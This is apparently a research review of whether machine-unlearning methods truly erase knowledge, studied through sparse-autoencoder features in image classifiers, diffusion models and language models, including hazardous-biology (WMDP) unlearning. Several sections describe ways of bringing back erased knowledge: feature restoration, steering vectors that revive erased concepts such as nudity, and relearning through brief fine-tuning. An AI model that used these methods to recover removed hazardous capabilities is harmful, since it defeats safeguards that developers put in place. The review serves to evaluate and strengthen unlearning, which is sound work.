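Few researchers have compared unlearning methods by their effect on SAE features, and the largest comparisons so far use image models. The restoration test by Jang and colleagues gives good evidence that the later layers of image classifiers can still respond to a forgotten class's features, but much weaker evidence that the features survived. For some methods, its results may even suggest the opposite of what happened to the features.

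### Putting a forgotten class back into a classifier

Jang and colleagues used a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The model was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and they fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. They then used twelve methods, including retraining, to make it forget either birds from CIFAR-10 or gas pumps from ImageNette.

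Their SAEs take activations from layers 8, 9 and 10 of the model's 12. According to Jang and colleagues' notes on the released files, each SAE has 768 features, the same as the number of entries in the activation vector, which is much smaller than usual for an SAE. The 20 bird features are those with the highest F1 scores among features active in fewer than seven classes.

For each bird image, the researchers ran the original and the unlearned model and changed the value of every bird feature in the unlearned model to

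$$\hat{z}_j = z_j^{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\left(z_j^{\text{original}} - z_j^{\text{unlearned}}\right)$$

with $\alpha = 10$. The SAE turned the altered values back into an activation vector, and the unlearned model's remaining layers processed it as usual. If the model now recognised birds, the researchers concluded that unlearning had only suppressed the features. The table gives accuracy on birds for seven of the twelve methods.

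| Method | How it works | After unlearning | Restored at layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Fine-tunes the pretrained model on the other nine classes | 0% | 95.7% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| SCRUB | Pushes outputs on birds away from the original model's | 6.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SalUn | Changes only the weights that matter most for birds | 0% | 63.3% | 72.8% | 96.3% |
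| SSD | Shrinks the weights that matter most for birds | 1.3% | 2.2% | 26.4% | 48.3% |
| CF-K | Trains the last K layers further on the other classes | 12.2% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 27.2% |
| Bad-T | Imitates an incompetent model on birds | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0% |
| EU-K | Resets the last K layers and trains them on the other classes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At layer 10, eight of the twelve methods exceeded 80% after restoration, and the same eight did so on ImageNette. Earlier layers gave less consistent results. SCRUB reached 100% at every layer on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNette it was below 1% at layers 8 and 9 and reached 95.9% at layer 10.

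On CIFAR-10, restoration was lower at layer 10 than at layer 9 only for the retrained model and Bad-T, both by less than a percentage point, and it was much higher for several methods. These results don't really support Jang and colleagues' claim that restoration peaks at layers 8 and 9, where they think information about the class is concentrated. A simpler explanation of the results is that a change at layer 10 passes through fewer of the altered model's layers before reaching the output, so it is less likely to be undone.

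They also say that methods that adjust outputs or losses only suppress features, while methods that alter the intermediate layers can delete them. They attribute the low scores of SSD, Bad-T and CF-K to "weight dampening", but only SSD dampens weights. On ImageNette, one test image is worth 0.24 percentage points in CF-K's results and 0.26 in SCRUB's, so the researchers may not have tested every method on the same images, which would make some of the comparisons uneven.

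### What a tenfold restoration measures

With $\alpha = 1$, the formula would restore each feature to its original value. With $\alpha = 10$, it overshoots by an amount that depends on how much unlearning had reduced the feature.

| Original value | Value after unlearning | Restored with α = 1 | Restored with α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 30 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A feature that unlearning has wiped out is amplified the most, to ten times its normal strength. If the unlearned model then answers "bird", its later layers can still turn a strong bird signal into the right label. But the signal comes from running the original model on the same picture, so the result doesn't show whether the unlearned model kept any trace of the feature.

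The case in the last row is a bigger problem for the test, because restoration doesn't change a feature that survived unlearning completely. If a method leaves all 20 bird features untouched and only breaks the link between them and the label, restoration has no effect, accuracy stays at 0%, and the knowledge is wrongly classified as deleted.

EU-K may leave the bird features in place even though it scores 0% on birds. It freezes the layers before the reset, so their computation doesn't change. If the reset begins after layer 10, the activations at layers 8, 9 and 10 are identical to the original model's, and every bird feature has a persistence of 100%. If the reset begins earlier, some of the features may be gone, but either way the new layers have never learned to use bird features. Jang and colleagues don't report K, so we can't tell from EU-K's 0% which of these happened. They also don't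 report accuracy on the other nine classes after unlearning, and a method can easily score 0% on birds by ruining the classifier.

CF-K also changes only the last layers. Restoring the bird features at layer 8 lowered its accuracy on birds from 12.2% to 0.1%, and Bad-T's from 9.5% to 0.5%. If the features had only been missing, restoring them should not have lowered accuracy. The SAE itself may be the cause, because the restored vector is a reconstruction and leaves out whatever the SAE fails to capture. A run with $\alpha = 0$, which passes the activations through the SAE without restoring anything, would show how much this step lowers accuracy.

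The most puzzling case is the retrained model, which had never seen a picture labeled "bird" in fine-tuning but recognised almost all bird pictures after restoration. Jang and colleagues attribute this to features left over from pretraining. Pretraining could plausibly have left such features, since ImageNet-21K contains many birds, and the checkpoint named in their released files had also learned ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes, which include gas pumps. But the high score fits equally well with the later layers responding to any strong enough push, wherever it comes from.

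Pretraining also doesn't explain how the model found the right label. CIFAR-10's ten output labels are new in fine-tuning, so the retrained model could not have learned to connect bird features with the label "bird". Perhaps it learned during fine-tuning to avoid the unused label on anything that resembles the other nine classes, and an activation pushed far from all nine then gets the unused label by default. The researchers could test this by giving features unrelated to birds the same tenfold push. If the model still answered "bird", the 95.7% would be weak evidence about bird features.

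A test that the retrained model fails can't show that other methods fall short of retraining. On CIFAR-10, L1-Sparse, which trains the model to use fewer weights, reached 97.6, 99.1 and 99.4%, almost the same as the retrained model. SalUn recovered less than the retrained model at every layer. Neither result is evidence of a failure to unlearn if the goal is to match the retrained model. The difference is clearer on ImageNette at layer 8, where L1-Sparse recovered to 84.7% and the retrained model to only 43.4%.

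Several of the missing controls would be easy to run. The code that Jang and colleagues released accepts values of 1 and 5 for $\alpha$ as well as 10. It restores features only on images of the forgotten class, so an auditor could also add the bird features to pictures of trucks. If the model then classifies the trucks as birds, the added features are enough to produce that label by themselves. Most importantly, the auditor should report each feature's persistence before changing anything. The researchers had to compute these values to apply the formula, and the values measure whether features survived much more directly than restored accuracy does.

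### Six ways to erase a concept from an image generator

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a newer comparison with better controls. It tests six erasure methods on 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, guided by a text prompt. The concepts are four objects, four artistic styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity. For each concept, the researchers trained SAEs only on the original model's activations, then used the same SAEs to read both the original and the edited model.

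They wrote prompts in pairs that differ only in the concept, such as a cat on a street and a dog on the same street. A feature's contrast is its average value on the cat prompts minus its average on the dog prompts. The share of the contrast that survives erasure is

$$R_j = \frac{\text{contrast}_j^{\text{edited}}}{\text{contrast}_j^{\text{original}}}$$

which the researchers cut off at 0 and 1. If a feature averages 5 on cats and 1 on dogs before erasure, and 2 and 1 afterwards, its contrast has fallen from 4 to 1 and $R_j$ is 0.25. Raw persistence on the cat prompts would be 40%. The contrast is the better measure here because it subtracts the activity that any animal on a street would produce.

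The researchers then chose 30 features whose contrast was reliable in the original model and weak in the edited one, ten at each of three places in the network. They combined the features' directions, weighted by the original contrasts, into one fixed vector for each place and added it to the edited model's activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,v$$

They chose $\alpha$ on one set of scenes and tested it on another. As a control, they built a vector of the same kind from random features. A concept counted as recovered if the chosen features produced it in at least 20 percentage points more of the test images than the random features did, and the difference was statistically significant. The random control rules out the possibility that any large push would bring the concept back. The vector is also the same for every prompt, so unlike the values in Jang and colleagues' test, it can't carry information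 about a particular picture.

The researchers could test only 67 of the 78 combinations of method and concept, because the other 11 had too few usable images. These are the counts by method.

| Method | Weights it changes | Concepts tested | Recovered | Recovered, of the five concepts tested with every method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | Cross-attention | 13 | 8 | 3 |
| UCE | Cross-attention | 13 | 9 | 3 |
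| SPEED | Cross-attention | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| MACE | Cross-attention | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| SDErasure | Cross-attention | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| ESD-u | Everything but cross-attention | 13 | 5 | 1 |

The image layers read the prompt through cross-attention. A method that changes only cross-attention can stop the word "cat" from having its usual effect, but the layers that draw cats keep their weights, so it is unsurprising that adding a cat signal directly often produces a cat. ESD-u changes the other layers, and cats and fire hydrants mostly did not reappear. But it failed to block bicycles, trucks and nudity, so changing those layers does not guarantee that a concept is blocked.

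The type of concept mattered more than the method. Objects and nudity came back in 26 of 28 combinations, but styles and copyrighted material in only 14 of 39. All five style recoveries were of Georges Seurat's dotted painting. Other styles may also have survived unlearning. When Shi and colleagues added the whole average difference between the two kinds of prompt, without selecting features, the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner reappeared. Thirty features may have been too few to represent a style.

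These counts are also biased upward, because the researchers tried two rules for choosing where to intervene and counted whichever worked better on the same test scenes. This is one reason they call the results exploratory. When they fixed everything in advance and generated new cat scenes with the UCE model, a detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images (15%) with the chosen features and in none of 48 with random ones. The exploratory figure for cats and UCE was 76%. The effect is probably real, but it is far smaller than in the exploratory results and would not have met the researchers' own 20-point threshold.

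The detector sometimes reports a cat when an image shows cat fur but no cat. Three people judged a sample of images from the same model and found a recognisable cat in the scene the prompt had asked for in 10 of 20 images with the chosen features, compared with 1 of 20 with random features.

The features that lose the most activity are not necessarily the ones the model needs to draw a cat. In a separate comparison on the UCE model, Shi and colleagues found cats in 21 of 48 images when they chose features by the importance score of SAeUron, an older erasure method. When they used their own rule, which favors features that erasure had weakened, they found cats in 8 of 48.

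The selected features also depended heavily on the inputs. The original and edited models normally produce different half-finished pictures, and this alone changes their activations. When both models received identical inputs at each step, the cat features still weakened, but only about 27% of the selected features were the same as before. The same effect is a reason to compare language models on fixed text.

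Shi and colleagues are more careful about the central inference than Jang and colleagues are. They found that the added vector can produce the concept even when the model isn't prompted for it, and they accept that the edited model may be building the concept from information in the vector. On their account, recovery shows that the edited model still responds to a direction taken from the original model, but not how much of the concept it had kept.

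Ellement instead trained SAEs on the edited models in *Evaluating Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2025 course project at the University of Toronto. The project used ESD to erase "cat" from Stable Diffusion and compared the average feature values for different animals. The cosine similarity between the cat and dog directions rose from 0.68 to 0.83, and the similarities between other animals rose too. Ellement concludes that several animals have merged into a more general "animal" direction, which would mean that the erasure damaged neighbouring concepts.

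The evidence is weak. The "before" figure comes from a model from which Ellement had erased Van Gogh. That model had its own SAE, so part of the change may be a difference between the two SAEs. Both SAEs were small and reconstructed the activations poorly. With one of them in use, a prompt for a dog produced blobs of fur, eyes and paws. SAEs this inaccurate could make different animals look alike in any model.

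### Language models: hidden or erased?

No published study seems to have used one dictionary to measure topic features across language models treated with several unlearning methods. MNEME, the crosscoder method of Kassem and colleagues, doesn't provide this comparison because each of its crosscoders has its own set of features.

The closest evidence comes from a test of whether a model still recognises a name. Earlier work had found some features that activate on people and places a language model has learned about, and others that activate on names it hasn't. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports how often each kind was active after different unlearning methods. Methods based on gradient ascent made the "known" features less active on the forgotten names but didn't make the "unknown" features more active. The differences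 between methods were small in the early layers and larger in the deeper ones.

This idea is useful for an audit because it doesn't need a reference model: any invented name will show how the model behaves when it knows nothing about someone. After gradient ascent, the forgotten names looked like neither known names nor unknown ones, which suggests that unlearning had disturbed the model's recognition of the names without returning it to its state before it learned them. But a model could stop recognising a name and still know facts about the person, or the reverse. The paper's own method changed both kinds of feature in the right direction. However, SAE features guide that method, so this result partly measures whether its training worked.

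More detailed evidence on how these methods hide knowledge comes from individual neurons. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, unlearned facts about celebrities from two language models with three billion parameters each. They measured each neuron's influence on the forgotten answer by

$$A_i = h_i \times \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

where $h_i$ is the neuron's value and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer $y$ after the question $x$. A positive $A_i$ means that the neuron makes the answer more likely, and a negative one means that it makes the answer less likely.

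Unlearning can make an answer unlikely by weakening the neurons that support it or by causing other neurons to suppress it. Suppose one neuron's influence on the answer falls from 0.6 to 0.5, while another's goes from 0 to −0.5. Their combined influence drops from 0.6 to 0, but only 0.1 of that drop comes from weaker support. The other 0.5 comes from new suppression, and if later training removes that suppression, the combined influence returns to 0.5.

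Yang and colleagues found this pattern on the celebrity questions for gradient ascent and the other common methods they tested, with new opposition growing by more than old support shrank. The measure is biased against this result, which makes it more convincing. The gradient of a probability is proportional to the probability itself, so all influences tend to shrink as the answer becomes less likely. This would make support seem to have disappeared, yet the researchers found that much of it remained.

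They also tested how easily the forgotten answers came back after a little more training. In the harmful version, they trained the unlearned model on a tenth of the forget set and tested it on the rest. In the benign version, they trained it on 1,000 unrelated instructions. The table shows the percentage of forgotten answers that came back. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to gradient ascent, and DPO trains the model to prefer a different answer.

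| Method | Llama 3.2, harmful | Llama 3.2, benign | Qwen 2.5, harmful | Qwen 2.5, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68 | 17 | 53 | 64 |
| Gradient difference | 48 | 33 | 28 | 23 |
| DPO | 32 | 15 | 48 | 36 |
| Negative preference optimization | 18 | 19 | 23 | 18 |
| RMU | 53 | 14 | 42 | 24 |
| SSIUU | 15 | 13 | 5 | 13 |

SSIUU, the researchers' own method, uses gradient difference but also penalizes changes in the negative influences, so the model has to lower the answer's probability by weakening the influences that support it. On Llama, this reduced harmful recovery from 48% to 15%, as we would expect if the opposing neurons had been hiding the answers.

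The ranking of the other methods is less certain. Many of the percentages match fractions such as 13/19 and 1/21, which suggests that each was calculated from a few dozen questions at most. A difference of ten points could come from two or three answers. DPO did better than gradient difference on Llama but worse on Qwen. The most consistent result among the standard methods is that negative preference optimization had the lowest harmful recovery on both models.

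Chance may also account for some of the recovery. Yang and colleagues stopped unlearning when accuracy on the forget set reached 0.33, about the score expected from guessing among three options, but they report 0% accuracy before the extra training. They may therefore have tested only the questions that the unlearned model got wrong. If so, random guessing would seem to recover about a third of the answers. The 68% for gradient ascent is well above that level, but most of the benign results are not.

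The study used no SAEs, so its implications for features are inferred. If the old support mostly remains, the features tied to a forgotten person should stay active in the middle of the network after gradient ascent, and an auditor would measure high persistence. The opposing neurons would be harder to find, because an auditor chooses features that were active on the topic in the original model, before the new opposition developed. That opposition might appear as a larger reconstruction residual, or as activity in features the auditor had no reason to select.

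### Some facts are harder to unlearn than others

The ranking of unlearning methods also depends on what researchers try to remove. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares the circuits for easy- and hard-to-unlearn facts in TOFU's invented biographies. A fact's circuit is the set of connections inside the model that produce the answer. Easy facts tended to use short paths in the early and middle layers, while hard ones tended to use longer paths that ended closer to the output.

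They used these circuits to build an easy and a hard forget set, then ran four unlearning methods on both. Scores are 100 minus a measure of how closely the model's answers still match the forgotten text, so higher scores mean more forgetting.

| Method | Easy set | Standard TOFU set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 50.4 | 43.4 | 33.2 |
| Negative preference optimization | 57.9 | 54.0 | 35.7 |
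| SimNPO | 67.3 | 65.5 | 47.9 |
| UNDIAL | 68.6 | 68.3 | 57.9 |

The methods rank in the same order on all three sets, but the choice of facts can make as much difference as the choice of method. UNDIAL scored 57.9 on the hard set, the same as negative preference optimization on the easy one, so the two methods could look equal if they were audited on different forget sets. These are output scores, and Cheng and colleagues didn't measure whether features for the hard facts persist more. Still, their results are a reason to compare persistence only between methods that unlearned the same facts, and they make it risky to generalise from one class of birds or gas pumps.

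In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) ask whether a method can make a model forget any item on request. Their training set pairs every color with every shape once, and each request is to forget one pair, such as the red circle, while keeping others, such as the red triangle. The task is simple enough that they could retrain a model without each pair to see what correct forgetting looks like. Of 20 methods, only retraining from scratch worked for every pair. So a method that passes an audit on one target may fail on another.

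They instead used an SAE to help an evaluator notice deletions. Like Shi and colleagues, they trained it on the original model and kept it fixed. An earlier experiment with 502 retrained models had shown why it was needed. The deletions in that experiment were certain because the researchers had left the examples out of training. For 7.8% of the examples, the evaluator missed the deletion when it used only the part of the activations that the final classifier reads, but detected it when it used more of them. An auditor who looks at too little of the model can therefore miss a real deletion as well as leftover knowledge.

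Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how many deletions a fixed set of measurements can tell apart. Suppose an evaluator computes a weighted sum of $d$ measurements for each of $n$ items. The sum should be large when that item has gone and at most a fraction $\rho$ as large when a different one has gone. Then

$$d \ge \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho^2}$$

For TOFU's 200 authors and a $\rho$ of 0.1, this gives $200/2.99 \approx 66.9$, so the auditor needs at least 67 measurements. Recording only the average activity of 20 features would give too few measurements to check every author separately, even if the features were perfectly reliable. The auditor could get more by using more features or by recording the same ones on different texts, such as questions about each author in turn.

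## What do active and silent features show about knowledge?

If a virology feature is as active on virology papers after unlearning as it was before, the model still represents something correlated with virology, provided that the dictionary fits the unlearned model and the labels are right. But the model may not have the knowledge that the developers wanted to remove, because it can recognise a topic without storing any particular fact about it. A model can also retain facts about a topic after the topic's features have gone silent.

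### Recognising a topic, representing a fact and using it

Some features respond to whether the model recognises a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had Gemma 2 models complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then recorded which SAE features fired at the last token of each name and gave every feature a separation score,

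$$s_j = f_j(\text{known}) - f_j(\text{unknown})$$

where $f_j$ is the share of names in each group on which the feature fires. In Gemma 2 2B, the best feature for known names fires on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". The best one for unknown names fires on "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist, and on "20 Angry Men".

The chat version of the model refuses to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but when the researchers strengthened the known-name feature, it made up an answer. The feature can therefore be highly active even when the model has no facts about the person. This example is extreme because the researchers added a vector about twice as long as the residual stream's own. Over 100 questions about unknown names, the same intervention reduced refusals only slightly. In normal use the feature does correlate with knowledge, since the researchers chose it for that. But unlearning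 could destroy the facts about a person and leave the model's recognition of the name intact.

A general virology feature is even weaker evidence of leftover knowledge, because it may activate just because of words like "capsid" or "host cell" in the text the auditor supplies.

To represent a fact, a model has to link a particular subject to a particular answer. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give the example of the band Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may be able to say where Oasis first played but not which band first played at the Boardwalk. The researchers call a fact encoded if the model can reproduce it in at least one setting that resembles its training text, such as a Wikipedia passage that stops just before the answer. They call it known if the model can answer all four of their questions about it, two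 in each direction:

$$\text{encoded: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for some } q \in \mathcal{E}_f, \qquad \text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for every } q \in \mathcal{Q}_f$$

Here $g(q)$ is the share of the model's answers to $q$ that are right, $\mathcal{E}_f$ is the set of completion tasks for fact $f$, and $\mathcal{Q}_f$ is the set of questions about it. On 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98%, but they failed to recall 25 to 33% unless they could reason step by step first. Neither model had undergone unlearning for these facts. A wrong answer after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that a fact is gone, unless the original model could answer the same question.

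Using a fact can take more than recalling it. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, a 2026 paper on unlearning, includes a direct question about how many seconds after liftoff the space shuttle Challenger broke apart (the answer is 73). An indirect question asks how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred, so the model has to identify the disaster before it can retrieve the time. A reverse question gives the 73 seconds and asks for the shuttle. The researchers consider a fact forgotten only if the model fails on every version. A spaceflight feature might well be active on all three questions even if the model couldn't answer any of them.

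An auditor testing whether a model still knows a fact needs text that leaves the fact out. If a passage says that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, features for the band and for nightclubs will fire even in a model that never learned the connection. If the passage stops just before the club's name, any representation of the Boardwalk at the last token has to come from the model. This test works only if the dictionary has a feature for the answer and that feature fires at the same token in the original model.

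### Do features encode single facts?

The most direct study of this question is by Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*. They gave Gemma 2 models sentences to complete, such as "The official language of Republic of Ingushetia is", where the answer is Russian. They set the most active features to zero and measured the relative fall in the probability of the right answer:

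$$\Delta\text{Prob} = \frac{P_{\text{before}} - P_{\text{after}}}{P_{\text{before}}}$$

They compared SAE features from three places in each layer with individual neurons that an earlier method had linked to the same facts.

| What the researchers removed | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the residual stream after the MLP (the second half of a layer) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Features of the MLP's own activations | 0.73 | 0.78 |
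| Features of the residual stream after attention (the first half) | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Neurons | 0.45 | 0.43 |

These figures are for all features with at least 30% of the highest activation. Removing only one feature after the MLP lowered the probability of the right answer by about 60%, so a probability of 0.5 would drop to about 0.2.

That is a large effect for one feature, but the procedure may have caused some of it. Chen and colleagues replaced the whole activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction, so each intervention also discarded whatever the SAE had failed to capture. Their appendix describes rebuilding the vector with the transpose of the encoder. If the code does the same, this would add further error, because the SAEs they used have separate decoders. Comparing each result with a run that uses the reconstruction but removes no features would isolate the feature's effect.

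A large effect on one answer also doesn't show that the feature encodes only that fact. The most active feature on the Ingushetia sentence might represent official languages, the Caucasus or Russian, and losing any of these could make the right answer less likely. Chen and colleagues tested features on groups of facts rather than individual ones, because each fact activates so few features that two facts could look separate by chance. They chose five relations, including official languages and employers, and varied the share of facts with these relations from 0 to 100% in a set of 2,591 facts. The mean activation of the associated features rose steadily with that share, while the neurons' activation changed little.

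This is good evidence that features respond to kinds of facts. But a feature for official languages could be just as active if the model had stored Turkish as the answer. Even a small language model also stores far more than 16,000 facts, so a dictionary with 16,000 features can't give each fact its own feature, and most facts must depend on combinations of features.

The researchers' attempt to erase facts also suggests that features don't each stand for one fact. They taught the models 1,500 invented private facts, such as a made-up person's social security number, then set to zero the weights they had linked to the relevant features. The edited models failed on about 80% of the questions about these facts and about 70% of the reworded ones, but they also got about 30% of unrelated questions wrong. If each feature had stood for one fact, the edit should have harmed unrelated answers less.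 This evidence is indirect because a single weight can serve many features.

RAVEL, a test in Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark, comes closer to isolating single facts. It looks for a set of features whose values, when copied from "Tokyo" to "Paris", make the model place Paris in Japan but still output that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how well the other facts are preserved. An auditor could use such a test on the original model to find a set of features that carries one kind of fact, then measure the persistence of the whole set after unlearning. This would be better evidence about a fact than the persistence of a topic feature, though the auditor would still have to use prompts that don't reveal the answer.

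### What a reference model would settle

Excess persistence uses a reference model to separate recognition of a topic from leftover knowledge, but such a model is hard to get for hazardous biology. The closest may be the language models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), whose developers filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data. An auditor using one as a reference would want to apply unlearning to an unfiltered model that was otherwise trained the same way. The two models might still arrange their activations differently, so the auditor would also need a crosscoder or some other way to compare them.

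One reference model may not be enough, because models that differ only in their random seeds also differ internally. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten image classifiers from scratch without one class of CIFAR-10. To compare two models they used centered kernel alignment, or CKA:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top,\ YY^\top \rangle}{\lVert XX^\top \rVert\,\lVert YY^\top \rVert}$$

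The rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the two models' activations on the same images, and $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ are tables of each model's dot products between the activations for every pair of images. CKA is 1 if the two tables are proportional, and it doesn't change if one model's activations are rotated. The results below are for the forgotten class.

| Model | Accuracy on the class | Mean similarity to the retrained models |
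|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 0.580 |
| Another retrained model | 0% | 0.800 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 |
| SSD | 0% | 0.603 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.087 |
| POUR-P | 0% | 0.627 |

All four unlearned models look perfect when judged by accuracy, but none is as similar to the retrained models as those models are to one another. The SSD model's similarity to the retrained models is almost the same as the original model's. Amnesiac changed the activations drastically without making them resemble those of a model that had never seen the class. An auditor who compared Amnesiac only with the original might mistake this large change for thorough forgetting.

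Even POUR-P, which was designed to act on activations, got only a fifth of the way from the original's 0.580 to 0.800. Yong and colleagues conclude that a model outside the range of the retrained models has not changed as retraining would have changed it. They do not draw the opposite conclusion about a model inside the range, because it may still retain something that CKA doesn't detect. The same caution applies to a feature whose activity matches the reference.

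### When a silent feature hides knowledge

Farrell and colleagues conclude that setting biology features to zero is ineffective for unlearning and that negative values are necessary. The figures they report for zero come from one feature and one question, about antibiotic resistance in bats, where zeroing feature 9163 left the right answer's probability above 0.99. Even strongly negative values made the model fail on only 19 of the question's 24 answer orderings. They don't report accuracy on all of WMDP-Bio with the features at zero, so the size of zeroing's effect across the benchmark is unknown.

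The model may not need much biology to answer some WMDP-Bio questions. Farrell and colleagues found that the longest option is correct in 42% of them. When they removed the question and left only the options, gemma-2b-it still chose correctly in every ordering of the options on 39 of the 172 questions they had kept for it. If a model can find the answer from the options alone, it may be relying on their wording. A silent biology feature would then make little difference, even if no other feature carried the same information. An auditor should remove such questions before testing whether answers depend on a feature.

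Probabilities close to 1 can also hide a feature's contribution. Let $m$ be the model's lead for the right answer, measured in log-odds, so that its probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

If the lead is 6 and the feature contributes 1 of that, setting the feature to zero lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.993. The lead falls by a sixth, but a chart of probabilities would show almost no change. The effect would be clear in the log-odds, or in the probabilities for a question on which the model was less certain.

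These explanations help reconcile the result with that of Chen and colleagues, who found that zeroing one feature had a large effect. They chose the features that were most active on each sentence and measured relative changes in the right word's probability in an open-ended answer, where the model could choose any word in its vocabulary. A fall from 0.9 to 0.36 counts as 0.6 on their measure, yet the right word might still be the most likely one. They also removed the reconstruction residual, which Farrell and colleagues may not have done when they set features to zero.

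A feature can also control what a model writes without storing what the model knows. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing a single French feature in Google's Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French but left its comprehension of French and its general reasoning on MMLU intact. An auditor who found this feature silent and tested the model only by asking it to write in French would wrongly conclude that it had lost the language.

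Other evidence supports the idea that such features control the output language. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) reports that changing one feature at one layer of a Gemma model could switch its output from English to another language with up to 90% success while preserving the meaning. For this to work, the model must represent the output language at least partly separately from the meaning.

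The French study concludes that changing SAE features affects what a model is inclined to generate but not what it knows. That is a broad conclusion to draw from languages, because the choice of which language to write in is easier to separate from knowledge than virology is. Another possible explanation is that Gemma 3 has several French features and reads French with the ones that the researchers didn't change. Suppressing every feature that fires on French text and retesting comprehension would help distinguish the two explanations. Under either one, a single silent feature is a poor guide to what the model understands.

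Knowledge can also sit in the reconstruction residual, which, as *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out, no manipulation of features can reach.

All of these experiments silence a feature while the model runs, without changing its weights. Unlearning does change the weights, and a change that silences a feature may also affect much else in the model. The experiments therefore show that knowledge can survive the loss of a feature, but not how often it does after unlearning.

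### When training lowers the features themselves

CRISP, the method of Ashuach and colleagues, unlearns by fine-tuning a model until the topic's features go quiet. Its unlearning loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} = \mathbb{E}_{t \in \text{forget}}\;\mathbb{E}_{j \in S}\left[\,z_j(t) + \lambda\, c_t\,\right]$$

where $S$ is the set of features that the method has selected for being more active on forget text than on retain text, $z_j(t)$ is the activation of feature $j$ at token $t$, $c_t$ is the mean activation of all features at that token, and $\lambda$ sets how much the mean counts. One further term keeps the model's activations on ordinary biology text close to the original's, and another does the same for a small set of sentences about the topic so that the model continues to write coherently.

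The table gives accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, with two other methods for comparison.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | High school and college biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% |
| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% |

CRISP has the lowest WMDP-Bio score and the smallest loss of ordinary biology knowledge. Its score of 30.9% is above the 25% expected from guessing, but this doesn't show that knowledge remains, because always choosing the longest option would score about 42% on the full benchmark.

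The fall in accuracy is evidence that CRISP changed what the model can answer. The loss contains none of the test questions, and the researchers tuned their settings on a separate half of the benchmark. The selected features' silence adds no independent evidence, because the training directly minimised their activation.

The features could go silent while the information stays. The public SAEs for Gemma 2 set any activation below a learned threshold to zero. Suppose the threshold for a virus feature is 2, and the encoder's value before this step is 8 on virology text and −5 on other text. If fine-tuning lowers the first value to 1.9, the feature is zero on both kinds of text and adds nothing more to the loss. But the later layers receive the activation vector rather than the SAE's output, and in that vector 1.9 and −5 are still easy to tell apart.

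Looking at features that CRISP did not select only partly solves the problem. The term $c_t$ averages over the whole dictionary, so when $\lambda$ is above zero, training also pushes down the unselected features on forget text, though much less strongly. Features from a different SAE would be better evidence. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that information may persist spread across many features and that they cannot guarantee complete removal.

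The same thing can happen with methods that train on outputs. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) selected unlearned models that matched the reference well on the phrasings used in training, then tested them on reworded versions of the same facts. Their scores were on average 2.82 nats below that of a model that had never learned the facts, which the paper treats as clear evidence of retained knowledge. If the score is an ordinary prediction loss, the unlearned models gave the forgotten answers about 17 times the probability that one that had never learned them would. Some methods, including gradient ascent and negative preference optimization, suppressed only the phrasings in their own loss. Similarly, good results on CRISP's selected features don't show what happened elsewhere in the model.

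### Why a feature with no effect on the output can still matter

A topic feature that survives unlearning may still matter to auditors even if the output doesn't depend on it, as in the zero-ablation result. The best reason for concern is that the output may come to depend on the feature as soon as someone trains the model further.

Dolgova and colleagues prove a version of this for the output layer. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations just before that layer on input $x$, and let the output be $W^\top \phi(x)$, where $W$ holds the layer's weights. The researchers compare an unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set, and suppose that the two give exactly the same outputs on some set of inputs. They then train only the output layer, for one gradient step, on one example $x_i$. This changes the output on another input $x_j$ by

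$$-\eta\,\left(\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x_j)\right) g_i$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output on $x_i$. Because the two models started with the same outputs, $g_i$ is the same in both. Any difference after the step must come from the dot products.

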